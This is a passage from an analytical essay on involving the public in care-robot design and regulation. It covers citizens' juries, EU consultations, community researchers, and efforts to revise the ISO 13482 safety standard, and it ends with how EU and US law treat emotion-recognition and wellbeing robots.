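In *Situated Participatory Design*, Stegner, Senft and Mutlu (2023) present a method that deals with the weakness of drawings. They tested it with residents and carers at a senior living facility. Residents help design a scenario and try it out in a realistic simulated deployment, and then care staff and others reflect on the result. A simulation like this would probably have shown, before anyone built the container, that residents would be startled and that the laundry bags were heavy. It would also give residents something specific to refuse, but the team would still have to decide beforehand whether a refusal could end the project.

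## Citizens' juries, public consultations and community researchers

Citizens' juries use deliberation, which is better suited than focus groups or drawings to the question of whether a care home should have robots at all. Nobody asked the residents of the WiMi-Care home that question. The Cambridge researchers recommended borrowing from citizens' assemblies, which are larger versions of citizens' juries.

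### How a jury differs from a focus group

The ACCOMPANY focus groups wanted a fall alarm that users could delay but never fully switch off. Suppose a council asks a jury whether to install such an alarm in its tenants' flats.

The organisers would choose jurors by lot, or set quotas so that the jury resembles the local population in characteristics such as age and education. People can decline the invitation, but a lottery still reaches some who would never have joined a robotics project's user panel. Many of the ACCOMPANY participants had joined such a panel.

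The jurors would then hear from witnesses who disagree. These might include a woman who supports the alarm because she once spent a night on her kitchen floor, and a tenant who opposes it because his or hers called an ambulance three times in a week. Jurors could ask the manufacturer how often the alarm goes off by mistake, then ask the tenant whether that sounds right. The focus groups had no opposing witnesses to question, which may be one reason they stayed vague about when the alarm should sound.

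A jury also lasts for days, so a juror can go home, think of an objection and raise it the next morning. At the end, the jurors write their recommendation and reasons and send them to the council, whereas in a focus group the researchers usually decide afterwards what to conclude from the discussion.

### Robotics4EU

Robotics4EU, a €3 million EU project that ran from 2021 to 2023, had some of these features. In autumn 2021, it consulted 742 people in 12 countries, mostly in the EU but including the United States and South Korea. Smith reports in *Paranoid about androids* that the participants organised 141 meetings themselves, each with four to nine people. Each group watched videos, looked at pictures of robots, held a discussion and answered questions, but heard no opposing witnesses and did not have to agree on a verdict. The Danish Board of Technology analysed the answers.

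The project also collected 1,232 survey responses and 60 interviews, according to Robotics4EU's *Charting the Course*. The participants included policymakers and roboticists as well as the general public, so the results are a poor guide to what citizens think.

Participants in the meetings were generally positive about robots, but CORDIS lists robots in healthcare among their three biggest worries, alongside military robots and robots with advanced AI. Participants found it more acceptable for a robot to care for older people or people with dementia than for children. The Eurobarometer poll could not have shown this difference, because it grouped children, older people and disabled people in one question. Ethicists may find this preference uncomfortable, since people with dementia are among those a robot is most likely to deceive.

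The other views that Smith reports are concerns that experts had been raising for years. Participants generally felt that robots could never replace human contact, and more than three quarters wanted engineers and designers to be accountable for what they build.

According to a preliminary analysis, the share of participants who felt positive about robots fell from 75% at the start of the meetings to 63% at the end. Mette Vinggaard Hellerung of the Danish Board of Technology was not surprised, because the organisers had asked people to think about possible negative effects. Without a comparison group that discussed something harmless, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from learning about robots and how much from the questions. But the drop is more believable because the organisers hoped to make robots more acceptable, so they had little reason to push opinion down.

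The project's full title, as given in CORDIS's *Robotics with and for Society*, includes "Boosting Widespread Adoption of Robotics in Europe". A Danish participant noticed this aim and told the organisers that "the EU would like to manipulate us into liking them [robots]". A citizens' jury could have asked whether wider adoption was a good idea.

In late 2023, Robotics4EU's *Invitation to Contribute to the Responsible Robotics Advocacy Report* (2023) asked for comments on draft recommendations, which were meant to combine citizens' expectations, experts' insights and the needs of industry. The project's summary of Robotics4EU's *Responsible Robotics Advocacy Report* (2024) lists the main ones:

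- The EU should set up an expert group to streamline the rules on responsible robotics, with clear guidelines on ethics and safety.
- Safety standards should keep changing as robots do.
- Small companies should get more help with legal and ethical requirements.
- Publicly funded robotics projects should make more use of experts on ethical, legal and social questions.
- Engineering and computer science students should take compulsory courses in ethics.
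- Employers, policymakers and workers' representatives should plan together for changes to jobs.
- Citizens should take part in EU discussions about robotics.

The last two fit what citizens had said. They had worried about unemployment, and 85% thought it important to consider citizens' views, although people who take part in a consultation were always likely to say so. The vast majority had also wanted robotics to be limited, not just regulated. In the summary, this became a call for clearer and more consistent rules, which a robot manufacturer would also welcome. None of the listed recommendations is specific to healthcare, despite participants' worries about it. Since the project combined three sets of views, it is hard to say what difference the 742 citizens made.

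A second consultation in 2022 had a more direct route to engineers. Robohub's *Have a say on these robotics solutions before they enter the market!* (2022) invited people to answer a survey about robots that were in development or had just gone on sale, and promised to pass the answers to the companies that made them. Søraa, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Engaging citizen stakeholders on the topic of social robotics in healthcare*, write that the average citizen has little say in how robots are developed. The survey let people give companies their views, but companies could ignore answers they disliked.

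### Two juries on medical AI

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe two full citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The juries considered software rather than robots, and had to decide whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if this makes it less accurate. The designers of a care robot that has to judge whether someone on the floor needs an ambulance could face the same choice.

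Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers advertised, mainly on a job website, and received 451 applications. They chose jurors to match census figures for age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also used a national survey on automated decisions so that the juries would have roughly the same share of sceptics as the public. Anyone with expertise or a special interest in the subject was ineligible. Jurors received £500 each, plus £25 for expenses.

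Some witnesses argued for one side, and others gave a neutral account. Three independent overseers checked the scenarios, presentations and questionnaires for bias towards either accuracy or explanation. The people who designed and ran the juries did not analyse what the jurors said.

For each of four decisions, jurors chose between three systems. System A gave full explanations but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and could show which factors mattered, but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave almost no explanation.

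| Decision | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors seem to have valued explanations most when the person could do something with them. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and someone accused of a crime can use it to challenge a biased decision. In Coventry, however, jurors compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". One juror had gathered from the evidence that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors made the diagnosis.

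By this reasoning, people might want different things from the same care robot. If it calls an ambulance, they may care mainly about whether the decision was right. If it tells the council that someone no longer needs an evening visit, that person will want to know why, so they can object. The Cambridge participants had asked for something different, a plain account of what the robot is and what it can't do, which could be provided even with System C.

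The votes on medical decisions went against the prevailing view among professionals. Position statements on AI ethics stress explainability, and van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, though it did not ask them to give up any accuracy in return. Doctors have to answer for their decisions, so an explanation is worth more to them. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a blanket right to an explanation might not serve patients well, and that the rules should depend on the field.

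The jurors added no new concern to the experts' list, but they weighed one of the existing concerns differently. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had helped to fund the juries and drew on their findings in the guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance advises organisations to consider the context in which they use AI. It still advises them to be transparent, so the jurors' votes did not excuse hospitals from explaining their use of AI.

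The choice of witnesses may have influenced the votes. On the medical decisions, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from the Stroke Association. On the other two decisions, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff, but not from a rejected applicant. Such an applicant might have moved even more votes towards explanation, as might a patient whom doctors had misdiagnosed without explanation for some of the medical votes.

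The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to make the options clearly different, and did not necessarily base them on how real systems perform. Van der Veer and colleagues note that a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one, in which case patients could have both accuracy and an explanation. The 33 votes for System C on kidneys are good evidence of what jurors would choose if they could not have both, but a hospital should check that it faces that choice before relying on them.

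The British government consulted the public specifically about care robots in the same year. In *Perceptions and acceptability of use of robotics technology*, Ogunshakin, Roberts and Busby (2019) report on a digital public dialogue for its business department, which covered people's hopes and concerns and where they would accept robots in care. A public dialogue shows officials what people think, but participants do not usually have to agree on a verdict.

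### Community researchers in three cities

Unlike jurors, who answer a question somebody else has written, community researchers can help write the question, or at least decide whom to ask and how. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) describes a project in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recruited two local people in each of Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. In late 2024, these six worked with 47 residents on what "public good" means and how AI might fit in with it.

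| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Overall subject | Apparently the institute, before it recruited the six |
| How to find participants | Community researchers, in a different way in each place |
| Whom to select | The institute at first, then both |
| Workshop activities, venues and food | Both |
| How to introduce AI | Both, with help from the non-profit group We and AI |
| Interpretation of the results | Both |
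| Writing the report | Mainly O'Keeffe, with additions from the community researchers |

The clearest change was to the selection of participants. Ninety-four people had expressed interest, and the institute planned to choose among them itself, to be fair and to avoid conflicts of interest. But its staff found that they needed the community researchers' knowledge of local networks to recognise such conflicts, and to judge whether a group would work and whether the researchers would be safe. They therefore shared the selection with the community researchers. The risk is that local researchers will favour people they know, but outsiders may miss local conflicts, such as two applicants running rival charities.

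Rae Turpin, a Southampton researcher, also wrote a handbook suggesting ways for participants to record their encounters with AI between workshops, such as diaries and audio notes. Over a third of participants contributed recordings, notes or interviews. The report recognises all six as co-authors, although its recommended citation names only O'Keeffe.

Southampton participants discussed AI in a care home. They listed everyone who contributes to a resident's care, including cooks, cleaners, podiatrists and funeral directors, and could not find any relationship that a machine could take over without affecting the rest. They wanted AI only for background tasks such as medicine records, ordering supplies and planning menus, and only if staff spent the time saved with residents. WiMi-Care's staff had similarly wanted help with transport more than a robot that served drinks. The Southampton group's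 condition addresses Sparrow and Sparrow's worry about fewer human visits. A care home could check whether the condition is met by comparing the minutes staff spend with residents before and after introducing AI.

In Belfast, participants role-played deciding whether the police should use facial recognition. British surveys show broad support for this, but the group felt unable to introduce it in Northern Ireland at the time, mainly because they distrusted the system for overseeing the police. A survey would probably have recorded some of them as opponents of the technology, although their objection was to the people who would be in charge of it. The Cambridge scholars similarly feared a robot that belongs to their employer.

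The institute also influenced the discussions. In three online sessions, participants learned that AI isn't artificial, isn't like a human, isn't always right and isn't neutral. Each statement is defensible, but all four encourage caution. The British juries' overseers might have asked for a witness who had benefited from AI. Even so, many participants were enthusiastic about using AI to diagnose cancer.

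### Co-researchers who use care services

The Centre for Care's *Technologies That Matter* project at the University of Sheffield studies the technology that people who receive care use in everyday life. A Design and Methods Group, which includes people with experience of care, helped plan the interviews, diaries and creative activities.

The project asks what a good life looks like and what part technology plays in it, a wider question than most of the robot studies began with. *Who asks the questions and who gets to answer?* (Pieroudis, 2023) contrasts this approach with research that offers people only one wearable device and asks what they think of it. Somebody could answer the project's question by saying that a cheap tablet and a reliable bus matter more than any robot, which would have been off topic in nearly all the consultations so far. The topic came partly from earlier discussions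 with people who had used social care.

People with experience of care also examined the draft application for ethical approval. They raised two problems:

- **Leadership.** They discussed whether people with experience of care could be co-applicants, which would name them as leaders of the research. Pieroudis reports that they will be.
- **Exclusion.** The draft assumed that the project would not involve people who lacked the mental capacity to consent. The group objected, and discussed how carers and supporters could contribute these people's views.

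Kate Hamblin, a senior researcher at the Centre, said the meeting "really gave me pause" about some of the draft's assumptions. The second objection matters for research on care robots because studies of robot pets have often left out people with more advanced dementia. The proposed remedy is only partial, because although a daughter can describe how her father reacts to a robot cat, she may also be the one who wants him to have it.

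The team finished collecting material in mid-2025 and is still analysing it. In the Centre for Care podcast episode *Technologies that Matter* (2026), three co-researchers discuss which technologies help people to live well and which merely cut the cost of care. So far, the co-researchers have most clearly influenced the research itself. They also helped to develop a board game about digital exclusion.

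### Who takes part and who has to reply

Payments to jurors in the two British juries came to £18,900, excluding the cost of witnesses and rooms. Robotics4EU reached about twenty times as many people by letting them run their own meetings, but these participants had no witnesses to question. Community research takes a lot of time. The six researchers in *Making good* met the institute's staff for two hours a week over eight weeks, in addition to local meetings. Technologies That Matter has taken more than three years, long enough for a company to redesign a robot.

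A large survey is still better for measuring public opinion. *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* reports the views of 1,092 people on 26 possible uses, from companionship to deciding which patients to treat first. According to the European Commission's *Paper on public perception of robots in healthcare* (2024), people preferred human oversight for tasks that need judgement or empathy. Respondents could not ask how such oversight would work on a night shift with one nurse on duty.

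A representative jury can also include few of the people likely to use a care robot. The British jurors resembled the population in most respects, but nearly all came from a job website, and van der Veer and colleagues suspect that people over 75 were underrepresented. Even a perfectly representative sample of 18 adults would include only about one person over 80. The other 17 could sensibly decide whether the council should spend money on robots, since they would pay for them, but they have a much weaker claim to decide whether that person must have one in the bathroom.

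O'Keeffe sought people whom research often leaves out, rather than a representative group. Of the participants, 26% said they were disabled and 33% said they had experienced poverty. But the project struggled to recruit men from poorer backgrounds, and most participants were between 25 and 54. Its conclusions about care homes therefore come mainly from people decades away from living in one, though some may work in one or visit a parent there.

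Neither governments nor companies had a duty to respond to any of these projects. The juries probably had the most influence because one of their funders was about to write guidance and wanted an answer. *Making good* addresses policymakers in general, so no particular policymaker has to reply. O'Keeffe notes that in 2016 a parliamentary committee called for more public dialogue on AI, and that British policy statements from 2024 no longer mention such dialogue.

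A 2026 report from the University of Edinburgh recommends a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI. This would help a little, because an assembly that still exists a year later can ask what happened to its recommendations. It would be cheaper for whoever commissions a consultation to promise beforehand to give a written, reasoned answer to each recommendation by a fixed date. A council could require the same of a robot manufacturer as a condition of buying its products. Such a promise would also make participation-washing easier to spot. If a jury advised against an alarm that tenants can't switch off, the council in the example could still install it, but it would have to tell the jurors why.

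## From robotics workshops to the safety standard for personal care robots

Companies and ministries were free to ignore most of the consultations described so far. They pay more attention to safety standards, because following one is often the simplest way to get a robot onto the European market. LIAISON, a project at Leiden University, tried to give people who deal with robots a way to contribute to one of these standards, ISO 13482.

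### What the standard covers

In 2014 ISO, a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, published ISO 13482, the first safety standard for personal care robots. Earlier standards protected factory workers largely by keeping them away from robots, which were often caged. That doesn't work for a robot that helps someone out of a chair, so companies got together to write a new standard, as Fosch-Villaronga, Shaffique and colleagues (2025) explain in *Science for Robot Policy*.

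The standard covers three types of robot. Mobile servant robots move around and do jobs such as fetching things. Physical assistant robots support the user's body and include exoskeletons, which are robotic frames worn on the limbs. Person carriers transport people. All three types are meant to improve people's quality of life directly, but the standard defines neither "quality of life" nor "personal care". It excludes medical robots, although they could easily be said to provide personal care and improve quality of life too.

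The safety standard for personal care robots mostly covers physical harm, such as falls and collisions. A robot that regularly frightened its owner without ever touching her could probably meet most of the requirements.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO standards are voluntary. In the EU, the Machinery Directive sets general safety requirements for machines, and harmonised standards fill in the details. The European Commission requests these standards from a European standards organisation to support particular laws. If the EU then lists a standard in its Official Journal, manufacturers that follow it benefit from a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume their robots meet the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO 13482 gained this status on 11 July 2014, according to *Accounting for Diversity in Robot Design, Testbeds, and Safety Standardization*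 (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2023).

A company that wants to sell a robot that brings people drinks can follow the standard's requirements on stability and collisions. It can also legally devise and justify its own tests, but most companies would rather not. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

Other standards cover robot ethics. BS 8611 is British guidance on identifying and reducing ethical harms such as deception, and IEEE 7000 sets out a process for turning people's values into engineering requirements. Neither gives a manufacturer a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Directive, so manufacturers have less reason to use them.

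### Who writes it

A working group on service robot safety in ISO's robotics committee is responsible for ISO 13482. EU law requires the European standards organisations to encourage consumer groups and social organisations to take part in their work. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *D2.4 Policy brief for standard and policy makers*, write that ISO and similar bodies welcome such groups but do not seek them out.

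This favours people who already know about the committee and can afford to attend. A manufacturer can treat an engineer's week of meetings as a business expense. A retired woman with a care robot would have to find out that the working group exists, then learn its vocabulary, and probably do it unpaid. Manufacturers also know much more about brakes and batteries, so a safety standard needs them, but they are less likely to know what it is like to depend on the robot.

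### Using a compliance tool to find gaps

LIAISON was an offshoot of COVR, an EU project that built an online toolkit where robot developers can look up laws and standards. The Leiden team included Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, who had helped run the expert workshops of 2015 to 2017. The team thought a tool like this could collect evidence as well as give advice.

*An iterative regulatory process for robot governance* (Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) gives the example of a feeding robot made from a wheelchair and an industrial arm. Its developer may find rules for wheelchairs and for industrial arms, but none for the combination. Normally the developer works around this gap and no regulator hears about it. Under LIAISON's model, the developer would report the gap to a shared database, which officials and standards committees would consult when revising the rules. The toolkit would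 then display the new rules, and developers could report problems with those.

The 2021 trial was simpler and used a Google Sheets file as its database. The team reviewed the literature, held three formal meetings with representatives of standards organisations and the Commission, and ran surveys on the standards for personal care, rehabilitation and agricultural robots. Two European networks, one for healthcare robots and one for farm robots, helped distribute the surveys. In April 2021, the team held an online workshop at the European Robotics Forum, a large annual meeting of the robotics industry and researchers. Workshop participants answered the survey questions using polling software.

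Few people filled in the surveys, as the policymakers had warned. In *D1.2 Report on usefulness of LIAISON*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) combined the survey and workshop answers and could not say how many people had taken part in total.

| Question | Respondents | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Have you used a standard before? | 33 | 77% had |
| Is there a link between robot development and the making of policy and standards? | 27 | 28% said no, and most of the rest said it was too complex, closed or limited |
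| What is your experience with standards? | 26 | 45% had a robot that fitted no category, and 40% did not know whether theirs was a medical device |
| Is LIAISON worth pursuing? | 22 | 79% said yes |
| Is five years too long between reviews of a standard? | 15 | 40% said yes |

These figures are only a rough guide. They cover people who build care robots and people who build farm robots, so they do not show that 40% of care-robot developers are confused about medical devices. Some of the percentages also don't fit the stated numbers, since 79% of 22 people is 17.4. People who attend a LIAISON workshop are also more likely than most to think LIAISON is worthwhile.

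### The gaps developers found

Respondents' comments on particular problems are more useful than the percentages. One respondent who worked on exoskeletons knew that they counted as physical assistants but was unsure whether medical device law also applied. The same exoskeleton might help one person practise walking after a stroke and another climb the stairs. EU law requires a device with both medical and non-medical purposes to meet both sets of requirements, so a developer who guesses wrong may leave out necessary safeguards.

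The workshop participants also thought the standard should pay more attention to children, older people and pregnant women. They pointed out that users differ in body size, reaction time and how well they understand what the robot is doing, and warned against treating any of these groups as uniform. An ISO representative had already told the team that the working group saw a need for more guidance on types of user. The 2014 standard included a promise to consider the same three groups, but Drukarch and colleagues found no change on this point in 2020.

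Ten respondents answered a question about whether standards were adequate. They wanted standards to cover psychological effects, privacy, ethics, liability and the environment as well as physical safety. The Cambridge researchers later also noted the gap in coverage of emotional safety.

The researchers themselves criticised the rule on autonomous decisions. A robot's mistakes must not cause "an unacceptable risk of harm", but the standard doesn't explain how much risk is acceptable. The rule therefore gives little help to a designer deciding how long a robot should wait before reporting a fall, the problem the ACCOMPANY groups discussed.

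Most of these gaps were already known. Fosch-Villaronga had published a paper on the standard's "confusing categories" in 2016, and the surveys were partly meant to validate what the team had found in the literature. The developers' main contribution was to show how the gaps caused trouble in practice.

### How far LIAISON heard affected people

Participants in the Forum workshop included developers, policymakers, academics, ethicists and representatives of interest groups. The project's reports do not give the number from each group or identify any participant as a care robot user. Drukarch and colleagues write that engaging "developers and end-users" helps reveal neglected problems, but add that the problems they describe came up in conversations with developers.

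Even when respondents listed the people they thought LIAISON should involve, they named developers, manufacturers, policymakers, standards organisations, legal scholars and ethicists, but not users. However, answers from 13 respondents to a separate question included a call for co-operation between user groups and the people who make policy and standards.

The project acknowledged the problem in *D2.5 LIAISON Lessons learned and evaluation report* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021), which lists "gap bridging with affected communities" as a point for improvement. The policy brief recommends involving patients' organisations and consumer networks from an early stage, and holding group discussions instead of relying on surveys. The evaluation also calls LIAISON useful for linking everyone concerned, "including affected parties", but this describes the plan more accurately than the trial.

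Developers were the right people to ask about some gaps, since someone who wears an exoskeleton to the shops has no particular reason to know which regulation covers it. But developers are poor substitutes for users in judging what is frightening or humiliating.

### An exoskeleton that did not fit

A related Leiden project, PROPELLING, tested the standard with people wearing an exoskeleton. The researchers spent two weeks at a hospital in Madrid with the Exo-H3, an adjustable leg exoskeleton that also supports the trunk. It is a research device, so exoskeletons on the market do not necessarily have the same faults.

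Three people took part in the first week: a woman aged between 18 and 35, a man aged between 45 and 60, and a man in his early seventies. The older man had a paralysed leg after a stroke or similar brain injury and had used a wheelchair for about eight years. People like him might benefit most from an exoskeleton. He could put the exoskeleton on but could not do the experiments, because it was not strong enough to support him and the test facility lacked safeguards for someone with his condition.

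In the main test, participants walked on a treadmill for about six minutes while sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing and sweat. The woman's stress reading reached the maximum shortly after she started. Before the test she said she was not afraid of falling, but afterwards she said she was. The other man found the walk much less stressful. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch suggest that exoskeletons may be more stressful for women than for men, but a comparison of one woman and one man cannot show this. Differences in their age, strength and expectations could explain the result just as well.

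The second week is more informative about fit. Eight men and eight women volunteered, by sex assigned at birth, and three of the 16 could not use the exoskeleton at all:

- A man was too large for it at the shoulders, back and abdomen.
- A participant with a short trunk and large breasts could not close it. Neither the design nor the test procedure had taken breast size into account.
- A woman 160 cm tall was so slight that she slipped through it.

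Some of the women who did fit into the machine, particularly those with wider hips and larger breasts, found it very uncomfortable and at times painful. A small sample is enough to show that a machine will not close around a particular person. A focus group might have missed the problem, since people rarely know their trunk length, let alone that it matters. But the volunteers were students, trainees and researchers, many with some connection to the test facility's research programme, so the week provided evidence that bodies vary but little about disabled people's experience.

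The researchers also triggered "protective stops" without warning while people were standing up from a chair or walking on a slope. A protective stop halts the robot to prevent harm. This is sensible for a robot carrying laundry, but someone halfway up the stairs may fall if their legs suddenly stop moving. PROPELLING concluded that the standard needed clearer rules on when and how an exoskeleton should stop and more guidance on users with different bodies, and that it should recognise fear of falling as a hazard. A CORDIS summary, *Laying down the rules for safer wearable robots*, also suggests a separate standard for each category of robot.

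### From a test to a rule in five steps

*Science for Robot Policy* turns these experiences into a general procedure. Applied to protective stops, it would go roughly like this:

1. The researchers identify the rules that already apply, in this case the Machinery Directive and ISO 13482.
2. They look for risks in published studies, talk to users, developers and policymakers, and read less formal material such as manufacturers' websites. They decide that sudden stops deserve attention.
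3. They test the stops, first in a simulator, then in a controlled facility, then in a "living lab" where people use the exoskeleton in ordinary life. They also watch for accidents once it is on sale.
4. They sort the results by type of failure, place and user, which might show that most falls happen on stairs.
5. A "knowledge broker", someone who understands both the research and the committee's work, explains the finding in a form the working group can use, such as a proposed change to the rule on stopping.

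Living labs should reveal problems that a short test misses. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues mention that Pepper has a fan next to its microphones, so it understands speech less well after a while in a crowd. Accident reports from the market would be harder to get, because companies may fear that disclosing faults will lead to lawsuits and bad publicity.

Users can contribute at the second and third steps, by describing problems and trying the robot. This is more than LIAISON achieved, but users have no vote on which risks to investigate or what the broker proposes. An exoskeleton user who cared more about getting to the toilet alone than about perfect stability would depend on the broker to pass this on.

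The model also lacks a demanding test of success. *Science for Robot Policy* presents LIAISON and PROPELLING, both Leiden projects, as evidence that its main parts work. It proposes future evaluation by asking stakeholders whether the results are useful and counting publications, citations and attempts by other researchers to use the model. None of these measures would show whether anyone had changed a standard.

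### What the revision took up

LIAISON published its recommendations at a good time, in August 2021. The project to revise ISO 13482 began that November, according to the *Robotics* page of DIN, the German standards institute. A draft went out for voting in August 2024. The final draft had been registered for formal approval by July 2025, but in June 2026 ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* page still listed it as awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition had not yet been replaced.

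The 2024 draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), deals with some of the gaps much more clearly than others.

| Gap | What the 2024 draft contains | Taken up? |
|---|---|---|
| "Personal care" undefined and categories unclear | A new title and scope, both referring to service robots | Largely, by dropping the category |
| Unclear border with medical devices | Medical devices still excluded, but a robot with several uses is covered if one of them is within the scope | Partly |
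| Hazards specific to exoskeletons | A separate clause on wearable robots, including shutdowns and collisions | Largely |
| Privacy and cybersecurity | A new clause on both | Yes |
| Psychological safety | A short sub-clause on mental stress, not among the main changes ISO lists | Little sign of it |
| Differences between users | No clause of its own, but a footnote on older people and children | Little sign of it |
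| Ethics, liability and the environment | A scope limited "primarily to human safety" | No |

Replacing "personal care robot" with "service robot" removes an undefined term, but "service robot" is very broad. ISO's vocabulary defines it as a robot that performs useful tasks for people or equipment, in personal or professional use. The draft excludes toys, so it might not cover a robot cat that its maker sells as a toy, even if a care home buys it.

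The clause on wearable robots most closely matches the Leiden research. PROPELLING had asked whether the standard should treat loss of balance after a collision as a hazard for exoskeletons, and the draft has a section on that hazard. The draft also covers putting the robot on and taking it off, and injuries to joints that the robot pushes too far. It has no separate section on fear of falling.

The footnote on older people and children is a much smaller change. It tells designers who use certain general machinery standards to consider whether the figures in them suit the robot's intended users. That could prevent some mistakes, but it provides much less than the guidance on different bodies that PROPELLING recommended. The draft's clause headings do not mention sex or pregnancy.

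None of this proves that the Leiden projects influenced the committee. ISO's list of main changes gives no reasons for them, and the working group had told LIAISON that it already saw room for improvement in the standard's scope and structure. The EU's new Machinery Regulation gave the working group another reason to address cybersecurity. *Science for Robot Policy* attributes the end of the personal care category to the ambiguities in the old standard but does not claim that LIAISON caused the change.

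The draft also has a new clause, several pages long, on robots that use lifts. A WiMi-Care resident had earlier asked how a robot without arms would use one, but there is no reason to think that the remark reached ISO.

Another standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is at an earlier stage. As of April 2026, it is a working draft of safety rules common to industrial and service robots. According to its scope, people of "any age or ability" can use service robots. The committee could invite some of them to comment before it settles the text, starting with wheelchair users and people the Madrid exoskeleton did not fit.

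## Participants' questions about ownership and data, set against current law

Some questions people ask in consultations are legal. In the Cambridge workshops, discussion of employer-provided robots led Axelsson and colleagues to ask whether a wellbeing robot should count as a medical device. In Canada, a researcher is studying with older people what should happen to a robot when its owner dies. In the United States, 72 adults have given their views on what a robot's maker owes families if the company closes. As of December 2026, the law covers employers and medical claims in some detail, but it offers much less when an owner dies or a maker closes.

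### May an employer offer the robot and see its data?

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies both to companies that sell such systems and to employers that use them. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes facial expressions, voice, posture and the way someone types.

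Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations also may not use data about someone's health unless a specific exception allows it. One exception is the person's explicit consent, and another covers occupational medicine under a duty of secrecy.

Suppose a Dutch insurance company puts a wellbeing robot in its office. Marit, an employee, tells it that she has slept badly since her doctor changed her antidepressants.

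| What happens | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| The camera registers that Marit is smiling | Outside the ban, since a smile alone is not an emotion |
| The software concludes from her voice that she is sad | Banned |
| The software concludes from the content of her typed answers that she is sad | Outside the ban, but the GDPR applies |
| The software notices that she is tired | Outside the ban, since fatigue is a physical state |
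| Her manager reads the remark about antidepressants | Almost certainly unlawful |
| An occupational health doctor reads it | Possibly lawful, if the doctor needs it and keeps it secret |
| The company learns how many sessions its 400 staff had in total | Probably lawful |

The ban has no exception for consent, so it would apply to the analysis of Marit's voice even if she had agreed to it and nobody at the company ever saw the result. There is an exception for medical purposes, and the company might argue that spotting sadness early is one. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines interpret this exception narrowly. It does not cover general wellbeing, and systems for detecting burnout or depression at work remain prohibited.

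The distinction between voice and text is hard to apply to a talking robot. The Commission gives a system that judges the tone of an article as an example of what is permitted. A robot that turned Marit's speech into text and analysed only the words would probably be allowed too. If the robot's language model instead worked directly from the sound, her tone of voice could influence the result, and the ban would probably apply. Marit would notice no difference between the two robots and might well object to both.

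Marit's remark about antidepressants is health data however the robot records it. The company could rarely rely on her consent to use it, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer's request. The company's safest course is to let an occupational health service run the robot and keep the records, and to receive no data about individuals. Even totals can identify someone. If a team of four has one session about medication, the manager has few people to guess from. Marit can ask for her data to be deleted, though Axelsson and colleagues cite a warning that this may be impossible once a company has used the data to train a model.

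This arrangement is close to what the Cambridge scholars said they might accept, but it would not address their fear of having to perform wellness, because neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifically stops an employer from making attendance compulsory. One of the scholars asked, "How do users know that the robot has their best interests at heart?" Marit can use the GDPR to find out who holds her data and for what purpose, but that only partly answers the question.

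The ban would not protect the scholars, because the AI Act does not cover a British employer's use of a robot on its staff in Britain. Britain does have similar rules on health data.

The ban is harder to apply in a care home, which is both the carers' workplace and the residents' home. The Commission justifies the ban by the vulnerable position of workers and students, so a robot that infers a resident's mood from her face is probably not banned. It would count as high-risk, a category with stricter duties that do not apply yet. But the robot would have to avoid inferring the mood of a carer standing beside her. A formal carer in ACCOMPANY feared that a robot would spy on staff, and this restriction would address a small part of that fear.

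### Is it a medical device?

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease, or compensating for a disability. Regulators determine the intended purpose from the label, instructions and advertising. The regulation's introduction excludes software meant for lifestyle and wellbeing from this definition.

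In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a system for recording electrical activity in the brain is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The maker in that case had said its system was not for medical use. Under this test, care robots are more likely to qualify than wellbeing robots. For example, a company that advertises a robotic arm for washing people who cannot reach their own backs comes close to saying that the arm compensates for a disability, which is a medical purpose under EU law.

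Under the US policy on general wellness products, a product's status also depends on its maker's intention, but only low-risk products qualify. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) excludes implants, products that pierce the skin and hazardous technology such as lasers. A small talking desktop robot would probably qualify.

In the following invented advertisements, the robot and its exercises are identical.

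| Claim | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| "Helps you relax after work" | General wellness | Probably not a medical device |
| "Teaches relaxation, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help you live well with anxiety" | Probably general wellness | Uncertain |
| "Helps treat anxiety disorders" | Medical device | Medical device |

The second claim follows the FDA's own examples, which include software that tracks sleep, work and exercise to help people live well with anxiety. The FDA permits such wording because the benefit is supposed to come from the healthy lifestyle. However, a different passage in the same guidance excludes products whose labelling, advertising or user interface refers to specific diseases. That passage follows a discussion of sensors that estimate heart rate and similar measurements, so it probably applies only to products with such sensors. A company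 that adds a heart-rate sensor to its robot may therefore have to remove the word "anxiety" from the packaging.

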